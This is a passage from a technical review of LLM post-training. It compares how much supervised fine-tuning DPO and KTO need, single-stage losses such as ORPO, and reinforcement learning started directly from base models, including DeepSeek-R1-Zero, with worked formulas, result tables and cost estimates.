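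Raghavendra and colleagues blame the reference model, because a base model rarely reasons in steps and DPO therefore penalizes moving towards that style. A little SFT provides a reference that already has it. If this were the main cause, weakening the penalty should help a lot. But when they weakened it by lowering $\beta$ on the base model, maths scores rose only slightly, with either 1,000 or 10,000 preference pairs.

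The maths pairs suggest a better explanation. The fine-tuned checkpoint that wrote both answers in each pair had already learned the layout. GPT-4o scored the answers for correctness and format, so some pairs contrasted good and bad formatting, but only where the checkpoint had made a formatting mistake. In the other pairs, both answers began with the same words and followed the same layout, so the DPO gradients for these shared features largely cancelled. A further experiment could test this by adding pairs whose rejected answers came from the base model, which gave bare numbers and left out steps. Those pairs would train the model to prefer the layout.

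### KTO at 8 billion parameters

Raghavendra and colleagues found that KTO had the same cold-start problem on maths as DPO. This casts some doubt on the claim by Ethayarajh and colleagues that KTO can skip SFT on a large enough model, but doesn't refute it, because the experiments included no models above 10 billion parameters.

Model size probably doesn't explain the difference in results, however, because KTO alone also held up on Llama 3 8B, a close relative of the model used here. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained that model on general chat data, whereas the maths runs required a particular layout that the base model rarely produced.

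KTO's loss rewards learning such a layout little more than DPO's does when both answers use it. Suppose that learning the layout raises the log-probability of a desirable and an undesirable answer by 5 each. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and the reference point at zero, the loss on the first falls from 0.5 to 0.38 and the loss on the second rises from 0.5 to 0.62, so the average stays at 0.5. Once KTO has separated the two answers, it does penalize a drop in the probability of both. That may be enough to preserve a strong base model's ability to chat without teaching it a new format, but neither study tests this.

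### The UltraChat sweep

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, varied the amount of SFT data while keeping the preference data fixed. They trained Llama 3.1 8B for one pass on 1%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of UltraChat (2,079 to 207,865 demonstrations). They then trained each of these seven models, and the base model, on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs with eight losses.

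Four of the losses, DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, are pairwise, which means they depend on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers. The other four, APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT, have a separate term for each answer, and Gorbatovski and colleagues call them pointwise. They removed the usual SFT term from ORPO and ASFT and trained with only the preference term, after a separate SFT phase.

All eight losses levelled off at around 10% of UltraChat, where they reached at least 95% of the AlpacaEval 2 scores they got with the full dataset. Gorbatovski and colleagues give a range of 5–10% in their summary. The point where the curves flatten is approximate, because each score has an uncertainty of about 0.8 and a 5% shortfall is about 1.4 points for some of the stronger losses, which scored about 28 with full SFT. But training on the first few per cent of the data gave a substantial gain over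 the raw base model for both pairwise and pointwise losses.

The learning rate and $\beta$ for each loss were chosen on models that had been through SFT on all of UltraChat, and the same settings were used throughout the sweep. Models with little or no SFT might have done better with settings chosen for them, so the sweep may overstate how many demonstrations preference optimization needs.

The chosen $\beta$ for DPO was 0.003, far below the usual 0.1, so even the run from the base model had a very weak penalty for moving away from the reference. Like the small effect of $\beta$ in the maths experiments, this makes it unlikely that the penalty is what limits training from a base model.

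With 1–5% of the data, DPO and IPO did best. Gorbatovski and colleagues point out that both use a reference model, but APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO also use one and did worse. DPO and IPO are the only two losses that are both pairwise and measured against a reference. Whatever the reason, this result counts against the reference claim. If a poor reference were the problem, SimPO and ORPO, which don't use one, should have had an advantage when the SFT model was barely trained. At 3% they did worse than even ASFT, which was otherwise one of the weaker losses.

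### One thousand or twenty thousand

Both studies offer "10%" as a rule of thumb, but that is 1,000 demonstrations in Raghavendra and colleagues' 10,000-example budget and about 20,800 in UltraChat. Even the smallest UltraChat sample, at 2,079, has about twice as many demonstrations as fixed the maths problem.

The percentages also have different denominators. Raghavendra and colleagues count demonstrations as a share of all training examples, and each added demonstration replaces a preference pair. Gorbatovski and colleagues count them as a share of one SFT dataset, and the preference pairs are additional. Their 20,800 demonstrations and 61,000 pairs would be an SFT share of about 25% under the first method, the share that often did best in Raghavendra and colleagues' larger budgets.

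The UltraChat sweep also sets a harder standard of success. Its 10% figure marks the point where more demonstrations stop improving a chat score, whereas the 1,000 demonstrations in the maths experiment only had to fix an obvious failure. A single maths layout is also much narrower than everything a chat model has to handle.

Some of the remaining difference may come from the batch size and the number of passes over the data, rather than the number of examples. Both also affect the number of updates, and the studies chose very different values for them.

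| SFT run | Demonstrations | Passes | Batch size | Updates (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghavendra and colleagues, 10% of budget | 1,000 | 2 | 16 | 125 |
| LIMA | 1,000 | 5–10 | 32 | 156–312 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, 1% of UltraChat | 2,079 | 1 | 128 | 16 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, 5% | 10,393 | 1 | 128 | 81 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, 10% | 20,787 | 1 | 128 | 162 |

The runs with enough SFT made about 80 to 300 updates, although their numbers of demonstrations differ by a factor of 20. The 1% run made only 16 updates, at a learning rate of $6\times10^{-6}$, about an eighth of the rate in the maths experiment. It may have fallen short because it barely trained. The similar update counts in the other rows could be a coincidence, since the learning rates differ and LoRA updates aren't directly comparable with updates to a whole model.

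Neither study varied the number of updates and the number of examples separately, but doing so would take little compute. Ten passes over the 1% sample would take about as many updates as one pass over the 10% sample. If the two models did equally well after DPO, the number of supervised examples needed would be closer to LIMA's 1,000 than to 20,000.

The quality of the demonstrations and their similarity to the preference data probably matter too. LIMA's answers were carefully selected, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo generated UltraChat in bulk. In the maths experiment, the demonstrations and the preference pairs used the same layout. UltraChat and UltraFeedback come from different models, so SFT on UltraChat prepares a model less directly for preference optimization on UltraFeedback.

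*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) provides some evidence on this mismatch from models that handle images as well as text. In one experiment, the preference data was built for another family of models. SFT on the chosen answers brought the model closer to that data, and DPO then trained more stably. Training with another preference loss, MPO, had an early turning point, which the paper interprets as the model adjusting to differences in format before it could learn from the preferences. If that is right, the number of demonstrations a model needs depends on how much its usual answers differ from those in the preference pairs, so a percentage of some dataset is a poor way to express that number.

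### Too much SFT

Once SFT stops helping, more of it could in principle do harm. Tunstall and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with one to three passes of SFT and one to three of DPO. The best model, which they released as Zephyr, had one pass of SFT and three of DPO. After more than one pass of SFT, longer DPO training made the model worse.

Overfitting during DPO doesn't by itself explain this harm. After one pass of DPO, the model ranked the chosen answer first on practically all the training pairs, a clear sign of overfitting, yet the best model's chat scores kept improving. The harm appeared only when DPO was combined with repeated SFT. One possible reason, based on Yuan and colleagues' condition, is that repeated SFT makes DPO more likely to lower the probability of chosen answers, but Tunstall and colleagues didn't measure this.

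Repeated passes over the demonstrations, rather than their number, may be the problem. A single pass in the Zephyr experiment covered about 200,000 dialogues, ten times the number at which results in the UltraChat sweep levelled off. Gorbatovski and colleagues used up to nearly 200,000 demonstrations, also in a single pass, and the extra ones brought little further benefit but no general decline.

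Repeated SFT can still help on some tasks. *From SFT to RL* (2026) tested models that look for security vulnerabilities in code, starting DPO and ORPO from checkpoints with different numbers of SFT passes. More SFT improved the results of both. ORPO was ahead after one pass, but DPO gained more from additional passes and eventually overtook it. A base model may largely lack the skill of recognizing vulnerabilities, in which case SFT has to develop that skill as well as a way of answering. One pass is a reasonable default for general chat but may be too little for a specialized skill.

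### What a budget buys

At Raghavendra and colleagues' GPT-4o prices, cutting the last few demonstrations gains little. A demonstration costs $0.0023 and a preference annotation costs $0.0011, so $23 can buy 10,000 demonstrations, about 20,900 preference annotations, or a mixture of the two.

| Share of money spent on SFT | Demonstrations | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 0 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 10,455 |
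| 25% | 2,500 | 15,682 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 18,818 |
| 0% | 0 | 20,909 |

Going from 1,000 demonstrations to none frees $2.30, which buys 2,091 more pairs, an increase of 11%. In the maths experiments, removing those demonstrations brings back the cold-start problem. Adding demonstrations is expensive. Of the two mixtures that performed about equally well, 5,000 examples with a 25% SFT share would cost $7, and 20,000 with a 75% share would cost $40.

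These prices leave out part of the cost of the pairs, because the checkpoint that generated the answers needed 1,000 demonstrations. A team with no demonstrations would have had to sample answers from the base model or use another model's answers.

Human annotation costs more, but the conclusion is much the same. At the prices the paper cites, 1,000 demonstrations cost $500 to $1,000, and 9,000 preference judgments cost about $6,000, so the demonstrations are at most about a seventh of the total. They would make up most of it only if each one cost far more, as answers from specialists might. At an illustrative $10 each, 1,000 demonstrations would cost $10,000, and it would be worth testing whether 300 are enough. Raghavendra and colleagues also recalculated their results with demonstrations costing up to ten times as much as preferences, and still concluded that some initial SFT is worth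 paying for under most price ratios.

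## Single-stage methods that put both objectives in one loss

A team can directly test whether a separate SFT phase is necessary by dropping it, rather than by reducing the number of demonstrations. A single-stage method trains the base model once, using the chosen answers in the preference pairs as demonstrations. ORPO is the best-known such method.

### What SFT does to rejected answers

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) begin *ORPO* with a pilot study on OPT-350M, an open base model. They ran SFT on the chosen answers in Anthropic's dialogue data. Although the model never trained on the rejected answers, their log-probability rose along with that of the chosen answers and was sometimes higher.

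Both answers in a preference pair are assistant replies in the same conversation, so SFT on the chosen answer also makes the rejected one more likely. DPO on a base model, by contrast, does little to teach what the answers share, because most of it cancels out of the loss. Hong and colleagues conclude that adding a mild penalty on the rejected answer during SFT is enough to align the model with preferences.

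### The ORPO loss

ORPO stands for odds ratio preference optimization. It scores an answer by its average token probability,

$$P_\theta(y\mid x) = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. (This is a geometric mean, so a single very unlikely token pulls it down a lot.) Write $P_w$ for the score of the chosen answer and $P_l$ for that of the rejected one. The odds of an answer are $P/(1-P)$, and the loss for one pair is

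$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log P_w \;-\; \lambda\,\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{P_w/(1-P_w)}{P_l/(1-P_l)}\right)$$

The first term is the SFT loss on the chosen answer, averaged over its tokens. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, is a penalty that shrinks as the odds of the chosen answer increase relative to those of the rejected one. The loss uses no reference model, so each preference pair needs two forward passes instead of DPO's four.

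Suppose the chosen answer has an average token probability of 0.5 and the rejected one 0.4. The odds are 1 and 0.67, so the odds ratio is 1.5. Since $\sigma(\log 1.5) = 1.5/2.5 = 0.6$, the penalty before weighting is $-\log 0.6$, or 0.51. The SFT loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. The table compares this state with two others that training might reach.

| State | $P_w$ | $P_l$ | Odds ratio | SFT loss | Penalty | Total at $\lambda=0.1$ | Total at $\lambda=1$ |
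|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 1.20 |
| Both rise | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 1.02 |
| Both fall | 0.45 | 0.20 | 3.3 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.83 | 1.07 |

In the second row, both answers have become more likely, as they would if the model had learned to use the chat template. The odds ratio hasn't changed, so the entire improvement comes from the SFT term. The third row shows likelihood displacement, in which the chosen answer loses probability and the rejected one loses more. This raises the total loss at $\lambda = 0.1$ but lowers it at $\lambda = 1$.

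Hong and colleagues saw a similar shift when they varied $\lambda$ on Mistral 7B. At 0.1, the chosen answers became more likely and the rejected ones didn't become less likely. At 0.5, their probabilities moved apart, and at 1, both became less likely. The model trained at $\lambda = 1$ did worse than the one at 0.1 on the maths, reasoning and extraction questions in MT-Bench, but better on humanities and role play.

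Their main runs used values between 0.1 and 0.25, which makes ORPO mostly SFT. The gradient of the penalty is

$$-\frac{1}{1+\text{odds ratio}}\left[\frac{\nabla_\theta \log P_w}{1-P_w} - \frac{\nabla_\theta \log P_l}{1-P_l}\right]$$

At the start of the worked example, with $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss pushes $\log P_w$ up with a strength of 1.08, of which 1 comes from the SFT term, and pushes $\log P_l$ down with a strength of 0.07. DPO pushes the two log-probabilities with equal strength.

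The factor $1/(1-P)$ in ORPO's gradient is close to 1 for an unlikely answer and grows as $P$ approaches 1. Hong and colleagues write the opposite, that it amplifies the gradient when an answer is unlikely, and they use the gradient to explain why ORPO learns quickly from limited data. The SFT term is a more plausible reason.

The argument for using odds instead of plain probabilities is sounder. If the chosen answer has a probability of 0.5, the rejected answer has to fall to 0.18 to reach a log-ratio of 1 when the loss compares probabilities, but only to 0.27 when it compares odds. In the paper's test on UltraFeedback, the probability version quickly drove the log-probability of rejected answers below −4, whereas the odds version did so only after it began to overfit. The difference depends on averaging over tokens, because the probability of a whole answer is so near zero that its odds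 and probability are practically equal.

### Results and baselines from 2024

Hong and colleagues trained the base models Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters), Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B with ORPO, using only UltraFeedback. In the table, Zephyr β is the released Zephyr model, and the AlpacaEval 2 figures are win rates without length control.

| Model | AlpacaEval 1 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, SFT | 48.37% | 0.11% |
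| Phi-2, SFT then DPO | 50.63% | 0.78% |
| Phi-2, ORPO | 71.80% | 6.35% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 71.34% | 4.96% |
| Llama 2 7B, ORPO | 81.26% | 9.44% |
| Zephyr β | 90.60% | 10.99% |
| Mistral 7B, ORPO | 87.92% | 11.33% |
| Mistral 7B, ORPO on a cleaned UltraFeedback | 91.41% | 12.20% |

The Mistral rows are the most informative, because Zephyr started from the same base model and also used UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2, the ORPO models scored 0.34 and 1.21 points higher than Zephyr, but each score has an uncertainty of about one point. On MT-Bench, they scored 7.23 and 7.32, against Zephyr's 7.34. ORPO therefore tied with Zephyr using one stage, about a quarter of the training examples, and no multi-turn dialogues. This shows that a separate SFT phase is not necessary for a good chat model by the standards of early 2024. It doesn't show that one stage is as good as two, because Zephyr was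 a single published recipe that nobody had tuned for this comparison.

The other baselines are much weaker. For Llama 2 7B, Hong and colleagues report that SFT alone and SFT followed by DPO both gave outputs that "could not be evaluated", which they take as support for ORPO. They don't describe what was wrong with the outputs. But Llama 2 7B is not hard to fine-tune. Tulu 2 7B, an SFT version of it, scored 8.50 on AlpacaEval 2 with length control before Liu and colleagues applied DPO. If SFT produces nothing usable, something has probably gone wrong in the training or the evaluation, and running DPO on that model is not a fair test of the two-stage pipeline.

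The Phi-2 baseline is also suspicious. Its win rate of 0.11% is about one win in 805 questions, yet the same model beat text-davinci-003 almost half the time. At $\lambda = 0.25$, ORPO mostly minimizes the same SFT loss on the same chosen answers, so it's hard to believe that the penalty alone raised the score nearly sixtyfold. The amount of training may explain part of the increase. Hong and colleagues trained the SFT baseline for one epoch, and DPO for up to three more after that. They trained ORPO for up to ten epochs and kept the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss. They don't report results for SFT under the same conditions.

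They also compared ORPO with SFT followed by DPO on smaller OPT models, where the baselines did work. The judge was a reward model they had trained on the same dataset.

| Model size | ORPO's win rate, Anthropic dialogues | ORPO's win rate, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 41.7% | 48.8% |
| 350 million | 49.4% | 50.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 70.9% | 57.8% |

Hong and colleagues interpret this as an advantage that grows with model size. Three small models are weak evidence for such a trend, and a later comparison at 8 billion parameters gave the opposite result.

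### Dropping the reference model is a different matter

Several other losses also need no reference model, but that does not make them single-stage methods. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) always started from a model that could already follow instructions. Their "Base" models had been through SFT on UltraChat, and their "Instruct" models were finished chat models from Meta and Mistral. Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe SimPO as a demonstration of single-step fine-tuning.

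In the notation above, the SimPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\log P_w - \beta\log P_l - \gamma\big)$$

where $\gamma$ is the margin by which the chosen answer should win. The loss has no likelihood term, so it shares DPO's problem on a base model: raising $\log P_w$ and $\log P_l$ by the same amount changes nothing. It also has no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Meng and colleagues say that a small learning rate and varied preference data keep the drift low in practice, which makes a good starting point all the more important.

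CPO does have a likelihood term. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, developed it for machine translation. If $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ are the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected translations, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,\ell_w - \ell_l\,]\big) - \ell_w$$

The first part of Xu and colleagues' loss is DPO with a reference that gives every answer the same probability, which saves memory and time. The second part is the SFT loss on the chosen translation, which they added to keep the model close to the preferred data.

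CPO was meant to get past the limits of imitating human translations, not to skip SFT. Its starting model, ALMA-13B-LoRA, had already trained on text in several languages and then on human translations. When translating into English, this model beat the human reference in 73% of cases on one automatic quality score. The evidence that CPO can work on a base model comes instead from Saeidi and colleagues' comparison.

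ASFT combines the SFT loss with a preference term that treats the two answers separately:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}} = -\log P_w - \lambda\big[\log P_w + \log(1-P_l)\big] = -(1+\lambda)\log P_w - \lambda\log(1-P_l)$$

The likelihood of the chosen answer appears twice in ASFT's loss. Wang and colleagues claim that the starting model hardly matters, but they tested ASFT only on Llama 3 8B Instruct. The model scored 32.5% on ArenaHard after ASFT, compared with 31.8% after DPO, 28.4% after ORPO and 21.9% before any further training. These results support using ASFT as a finishing step but don't show whether it can replace SFT.

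| Loss | Reference model | Likelihood term | Starting model in the original experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | No | SFT model |
| SimPO | No | No | SFT model or finished chat model |
| CPO | No | Yes | Fine-tuned translation model |
| ASFT | No | Yes | Finished chat model |
| ORPO | No | Yes | Base model |

### One stage against two on the same data

Gorbatovski and colleagues ran the comparison that the ORPO paper lacks. They trained Llama 3.1 8B only on UltraFeedback and used the chosen answers from the preference pairs for SFT, so the two-stage runs had no extra data. They tried three learning rates, four values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1, and one or two epochs for the single-stage runs. The two-stage runs had one epoch of SFT and one of preference training. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled, with uncertainties of 0.4 to 0.9.

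| Starting model | Training | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SFT | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| Base | Full ORPO loss | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| Base | Full ASFT loss | 14.5 | 7.5 |
| SFT | Full ORPO loss | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| SFT | Full ASFT loss | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| SFT | ORPO's preference term only | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| SFT | ASFT's preference term only | 16.4 | 10.6 |
| SFT | DPO | 23.4 | 17.5 |

Training with either single-stage loss scored more than twice as high as SFT, so a base model can learn both to converse and to prefer better answers from one loss. But ORPO applied to the base model scored 8.6 points lower than SFT followed by DPO. The gap disappeared when Gorbatovski and colleagues moved ORPO's likelihood training into a separate phase.

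The full ORPO loss did no better from the SFT model than from the base model. The score rose only when the second stage left out the SFT term, so a poor starting point wasn't the main problem with the single-stage run. The SFT term seems to hinder training once the model can answer. It keeps training the model to imitate the chosen answers, which yields only 6.7 points on its own.

The learning rate is probably a second handicap, because a single-stage run has to use the same rate for learning to answer and learning to rank answers. The best single-stage ORPO run used $1\times10^{-5}$, but when applied after SFT, ORPO's preference term worked best at $5\times10^{-7}$, twenty times lower.

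Meng and colleagues' results fit this explanation only loosely. On Mistral 7B after SFT, the four losses with a likelihood term had length-controlled scores between 9.8 (CPO) and 14.7 (ORPO), compared with 15.1 for DPO and 21.5 for SimPO. But IPO and KTO, which have no such term, scored 11.8 and 13.1, so other features of the losses must also matter.

The single-stage runs in the controlled test did best at $\lambda = 1$, the largest value tried, so a larger value might have narrowed the gap. A schedule that starts with pure SFT and gradually shifts weight to the preference term might also have narrowed it, though that would amount to two stages without a boundary between them. The test covers only one base model and one dataset, but a gap of nearly nine points is still too large to dismiss.

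The single-stage run also did not clearly use less compute. Two epochs of the full ORPO loss process four answers per prompt (the chosen and the rejected one, twice each), while one epoch of SFT followed by one epoch of ORPO's preference term processes three. Neither recipe needs a reference model. The single stage does save the work of setting up and tuning a second run.

### Whether the preference term already contains SFT

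Gorbatovski and colleagues had an algebraic reason for suspecting that the SFT term was redundant. ASFT's preference term already includes the SFT loss, and ORPO's can be rearranged to look similar. Since $\sigma(\log r) = r/(1+r)$, substituting the odds ratio for $r$ gives

$$-\log\frac{P_w(1-P_l)}{P_w(1-P_l)+P_l(1-P_w)}$$

and splitting the logarithm gives

$$-\log P_w - \log(1-P_l) + \log\big(P_w(1-P_l)+P_l(1-P_w)\big)$$

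The first two terms add up to ASFT's preference term. The third is never positive, so ORPO's loss is never higher than ASFT's for the same $\lambda$. At the start of the worked example, the three terms are 0.69, 0.51 and −0.69, which add up to the penalty of 0.51.

In ASFT, the SFT term duplicates a term already in the loss. With $\lambda = 1$, removing it only changes the weights on the two logarithms, from 2 and 1 to 1 and 1. This may be why a separate SFT phase improved ASFT by only 1.9 points.

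For ORPO, the rearrangement is misleading because the extra logarithm cancels most of the incentive to raise likelihood. Suppose a poorly adapted model gives the chosen answer an average token probability of 0.02 and the rejected one 0.01, and then doubles both. The SFT loss falls by 0.69, but ORPO's preference term falls by only 0.003. On its own, that term rewards the gap between the answers, much as DPO does. ORPO therefore needs likelihood training, either in the same loss or in an earlier phase, and the earlier phase worked far better in this test.

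### Tuning β, and losses that suit different stages

The published versions of ORPO and ASFT have no $\beta$. Gorbatovski and colleagues added a $\beta$ that multiplies the log-odds inside $\sigma$, so that $\beta = 1$ gives the original preference term. On Llama 3.1 8B after SFT on UltraChat, the best $\beta$ they found improved AlpacaEval 2 results over $\beta = 1$ by 3.46 points for ORPO and 8.27 for ASFT. When they trained Llama 3.2 3B to summarize Reddit posts, the gains were 7.0 points for ORPO and 43.4 for ASFT.

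The runs with and without tuning $\beta$ both had a separate SFT phase, so these gains are in addition to any benefit from that phase. In the abstract of an earlier version, Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the 3.46 and 8.27 points to the SFT phase and $\beta$ together, but in the full paper's experiment they changed only $\beta$.

With $\beta$ tuned for every method, ORPO's preference term scored 20.9% on ArenaHard and DPO scored 19.0%, a difference within the uncertainty, while ASFT scored 13.5%. ASFT also scored lower on six maths tests with checkable answers, where Qwen2.5 14B averaged 32.8% after SFT with either DPO or ORPO's term, 30.8% with ASFT's, and 24.0% with SFT alone. At 7 billion parameters, pairwise and pointwise losses did about equally well on these maths tests.

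Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that the pointwise losses make a model learn more than it needs to. Some prompts lead a model to score all answers high or all answers low. A pointwise loss trains the model to change this overall level as well as the order of the answers, whereas a pairwise loss does not depend on the level. They argue that this matters when a model has enough capacity to correct the level but not enough to also learn the hardest comparisons. Experiments with very small neural networks supported the idea, though these networks scored pairs of numbers and wrote no text.

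Changing the overall likelihood of answers is useful for a base model, because it learns to answer as all well-formed answers become more likely. This would explain why CPO and KTO did better than DPO and IPO on a base model in Saeidi and colleagues' comparison, while pairwise losses have the advantage after SFT. A single-stage method has to use one loss for both situations.

Feng and Pilanci's results and *From SFT to RL* both suggest that ORPO does best relative to DPO when a model has had little SFT. This makes ORPO a sensible choice for a team that wants a usable model from one training run. A shortage of demonstrations is a weaker reason to choose it, because a team can also run SFT separately on the chosen answers that ORPO imitates, as Gorbatovski and colleagues did in their best runs on UltraFeedback alone.

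## Reinforcement learning started directly from base models

ORPO teaches a base model to answer by having it imitate the chosen answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) can work without imitation, because the model writes its own answers and a scorer grades them. Training on these answers also exposes the base model's faults, so RL can penalize answers that never end, which are rare in preference pairs from chat models. But RL can't reinforce an answer the model never writes.

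### How a base model gets a training signal

Most recent experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a simpler relative of PPO. For each prompt $x$, the model writes a group of $G$ answers, and the scorer gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. In the version that Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) use in *DeepSeek-R1*, the advantage of an answer is its distance from the group's average reward, in standard deviations:

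$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If we leave out the penalty for drifting from the reference model, the first update after sampling moves the weights along

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

Each answer contributes an SFT step multiplied by its advantage, so the step is reversed for answers that score below the average, making them less likely. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a maths problem, earning 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong attempt's is −0.38. If all eight are wrong, the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

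The severity of the cold-start problem depends on how often the base model already succeeds. If it solves a problem in 10% of attempts, 57% of groups of eight attempts will contain at least one success. At a 1% success rate, the share is 8%, and at 0.1% it is below 1%. A reward model trained on preferences reduces this problem because it gives graded scores. Even when all eight answers are bad, their scores differ, so training can start by favouring the least bad.

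Like DPO, GRPO depends on differences between answers. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so features that all the answers share tend to cancel. But when a base model generates the group, some answers stop on time and others run on, so the closing marker differs too. Fresh samples also expose side effects. In the earlier example, DPO did not penalize a model that put 0.8 of its probability on a third answer outside the pair. The chance that eight samples would all miss that answer is $0.2^8$, or about three in a million, so the scorer would almost certainly receive it.

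A prompt can make good answers more frequent before RL begins. Guo and colleagues' template describes a conversation in which an assistant first reasons and then answers, with a pair of tags around each part. The base model then only has to continue the document in the format described. But in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran RL on ten base models and found that complex prompts often made training unstable when a model was poor at following instructions. They used simpler prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and the two smallest Qwen2.5 models.

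### Early RLHF without demonstrations

Early work on RL from human preferences skipped the SFT stage for some tasks. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. They added "TL;DR:" to the end of each text, which was enough to make GPT-2 attempt a summary. Labelers picked the best of four summaries, and the team trained a reward model on 60,000 of these choices. They then used PPO to train GPT-2 on the reward model's scores, with a penalty for diverging from the pretrained model. They also ran the same training on a copy of GPT-2 that had first gone through SFT on human-written summaries.

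Labelers preferred the model without SFT to the one with it, by 80% to 20% on Reddit posts and 74% to 26% on news. They also preferred its summaries to the human-written ones, which made the researchers suspicious. The table gives ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the human summaries, and the number of summaries out of 30 that the researchers judged accurate.

| Training of GPT-2 | ROUGE, Reddit | ROUGE, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
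|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | 20.6 | 6 | 6 |
| SFT | 11.9 | 31.1 | 8 | 19 |
| RL | 11.2 | 28.7 | 26 | 29 |
| SFT, then RL | 12.5 | 31.6 | 11 | 20 |

The model without SFT learned to copy. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news, compared with 6% and 30% for the model that had SFT first. Ziegler and colleagues explain that GPT-2 sometimes copied before training, and RL reinforced this because the copied summaries were accurate. The share of its news summaries that opened with the article's first three words rose from 10% before training to 78% after. The labelers had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but none to penalize copying, and some probably used copying as a quick check for accuracy.

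So RL worked without SFT here, in the sense that it raised the reward, and SFT changed which kind of summary RL settled on. The same experiments show that a reward can teach a model where to stop. A summary with no line break in the right range of positions got a fixed score of −1. (For a second set of tasks, which involved continuing stories in a given style, the team did first fine-tune GPT-2 on a collection of books, though not on examples of the style.)

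Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a substitute for SFT called context distillation. The researchers used a long prompt that makes a base model behave like a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. They put it in front of many texts and stored the probabilities the model gave to each next token. Then they fine-tuned the model to give the same probabilities without the prompt, using the KL divergence as the loss. They started RL from the resulting model.

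Half of the texts came from the pretraining data. The other half were Stack Exchange questions with top-rated answers, formatted as conversations between a human and an assistant. The model therefore saw good answers in a chat format, but it was trained to match its own prompted behaviour rather than to reproduce the answers. This is evidence that RLHF can start without ordinary demonstrations, but not that it can start without a preparatory phase, since context distillation is itself a preparatory phase.

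### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a much larger experiment, in which Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model, with GRPO and no SFT. They called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and researchers now call RL from a base model zero RL. The training questions came from maths, programming, science and logic. One part of the reward depended on whether the final answer was correct or the program passed its tests. A second part, weighted equally, depended on whether the model put its reasoning inside the right tags.

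Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a math competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer and began to include checks and alternative approaches. The cold-start problem was mild because about one in six of the model's attempts were correct at the start, which gave training plenty of correct answers to reinforce.

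The starting model had probably also learned something from demonstrations. Its pretraining data included a lot of mathematical and programming text, and Guo and colleagues found that some of the web pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. They say they did not deliberately add synthetic data. The 2024 web contains a lot of text written by AI assistants, unlike the data used to pretrain GPT-3.

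R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make a usable product, DeepSeek started again from the base model and trained R1 in four stages. It began with SFT on a small "cold-start" set of thousands of examples, then ran RL on reasoning tasks. A larger round of SFT added writing and other general tasks, and a final round of RL combined checkable rewards with scores from reward models trained on preferences.

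| Model | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (RL only) | 46.6 | 24.7 | 53.6 | 77.9 |
| After cold-start SFT | 71.7 | 50.1 | 77.0 | 59.0 |
| After the first RL stage | 72.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 | 74.0 |
| After the second SFT stage | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 | 78.1 |
| R1 (after the second RL stage) | 83.3 | 87.6 | 92.3 | 79.8 |

Compared with R1-Zero, training on the small SFT set doubled the AlpacaEval 2 score and raised instruction following by 25 points, but the AIME score was 19 points lower. RL on reasoning then recovered most of the AIME loss and improved chat only slightly.

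The name "cold start" is misleading, because RL from the base model had not failed. Guo and colleagues describe the reason for the cold-start set as mainly "product-driven": users like reasoning that reads naturally and stays in one language. Most of the raw material for this SFT data came from R1-Zero, which had learned its reasoning through RL on the base model. The team sampled its solutions, kept those that were correct and readable, and had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them, guided by examples that human annotators had reworked.

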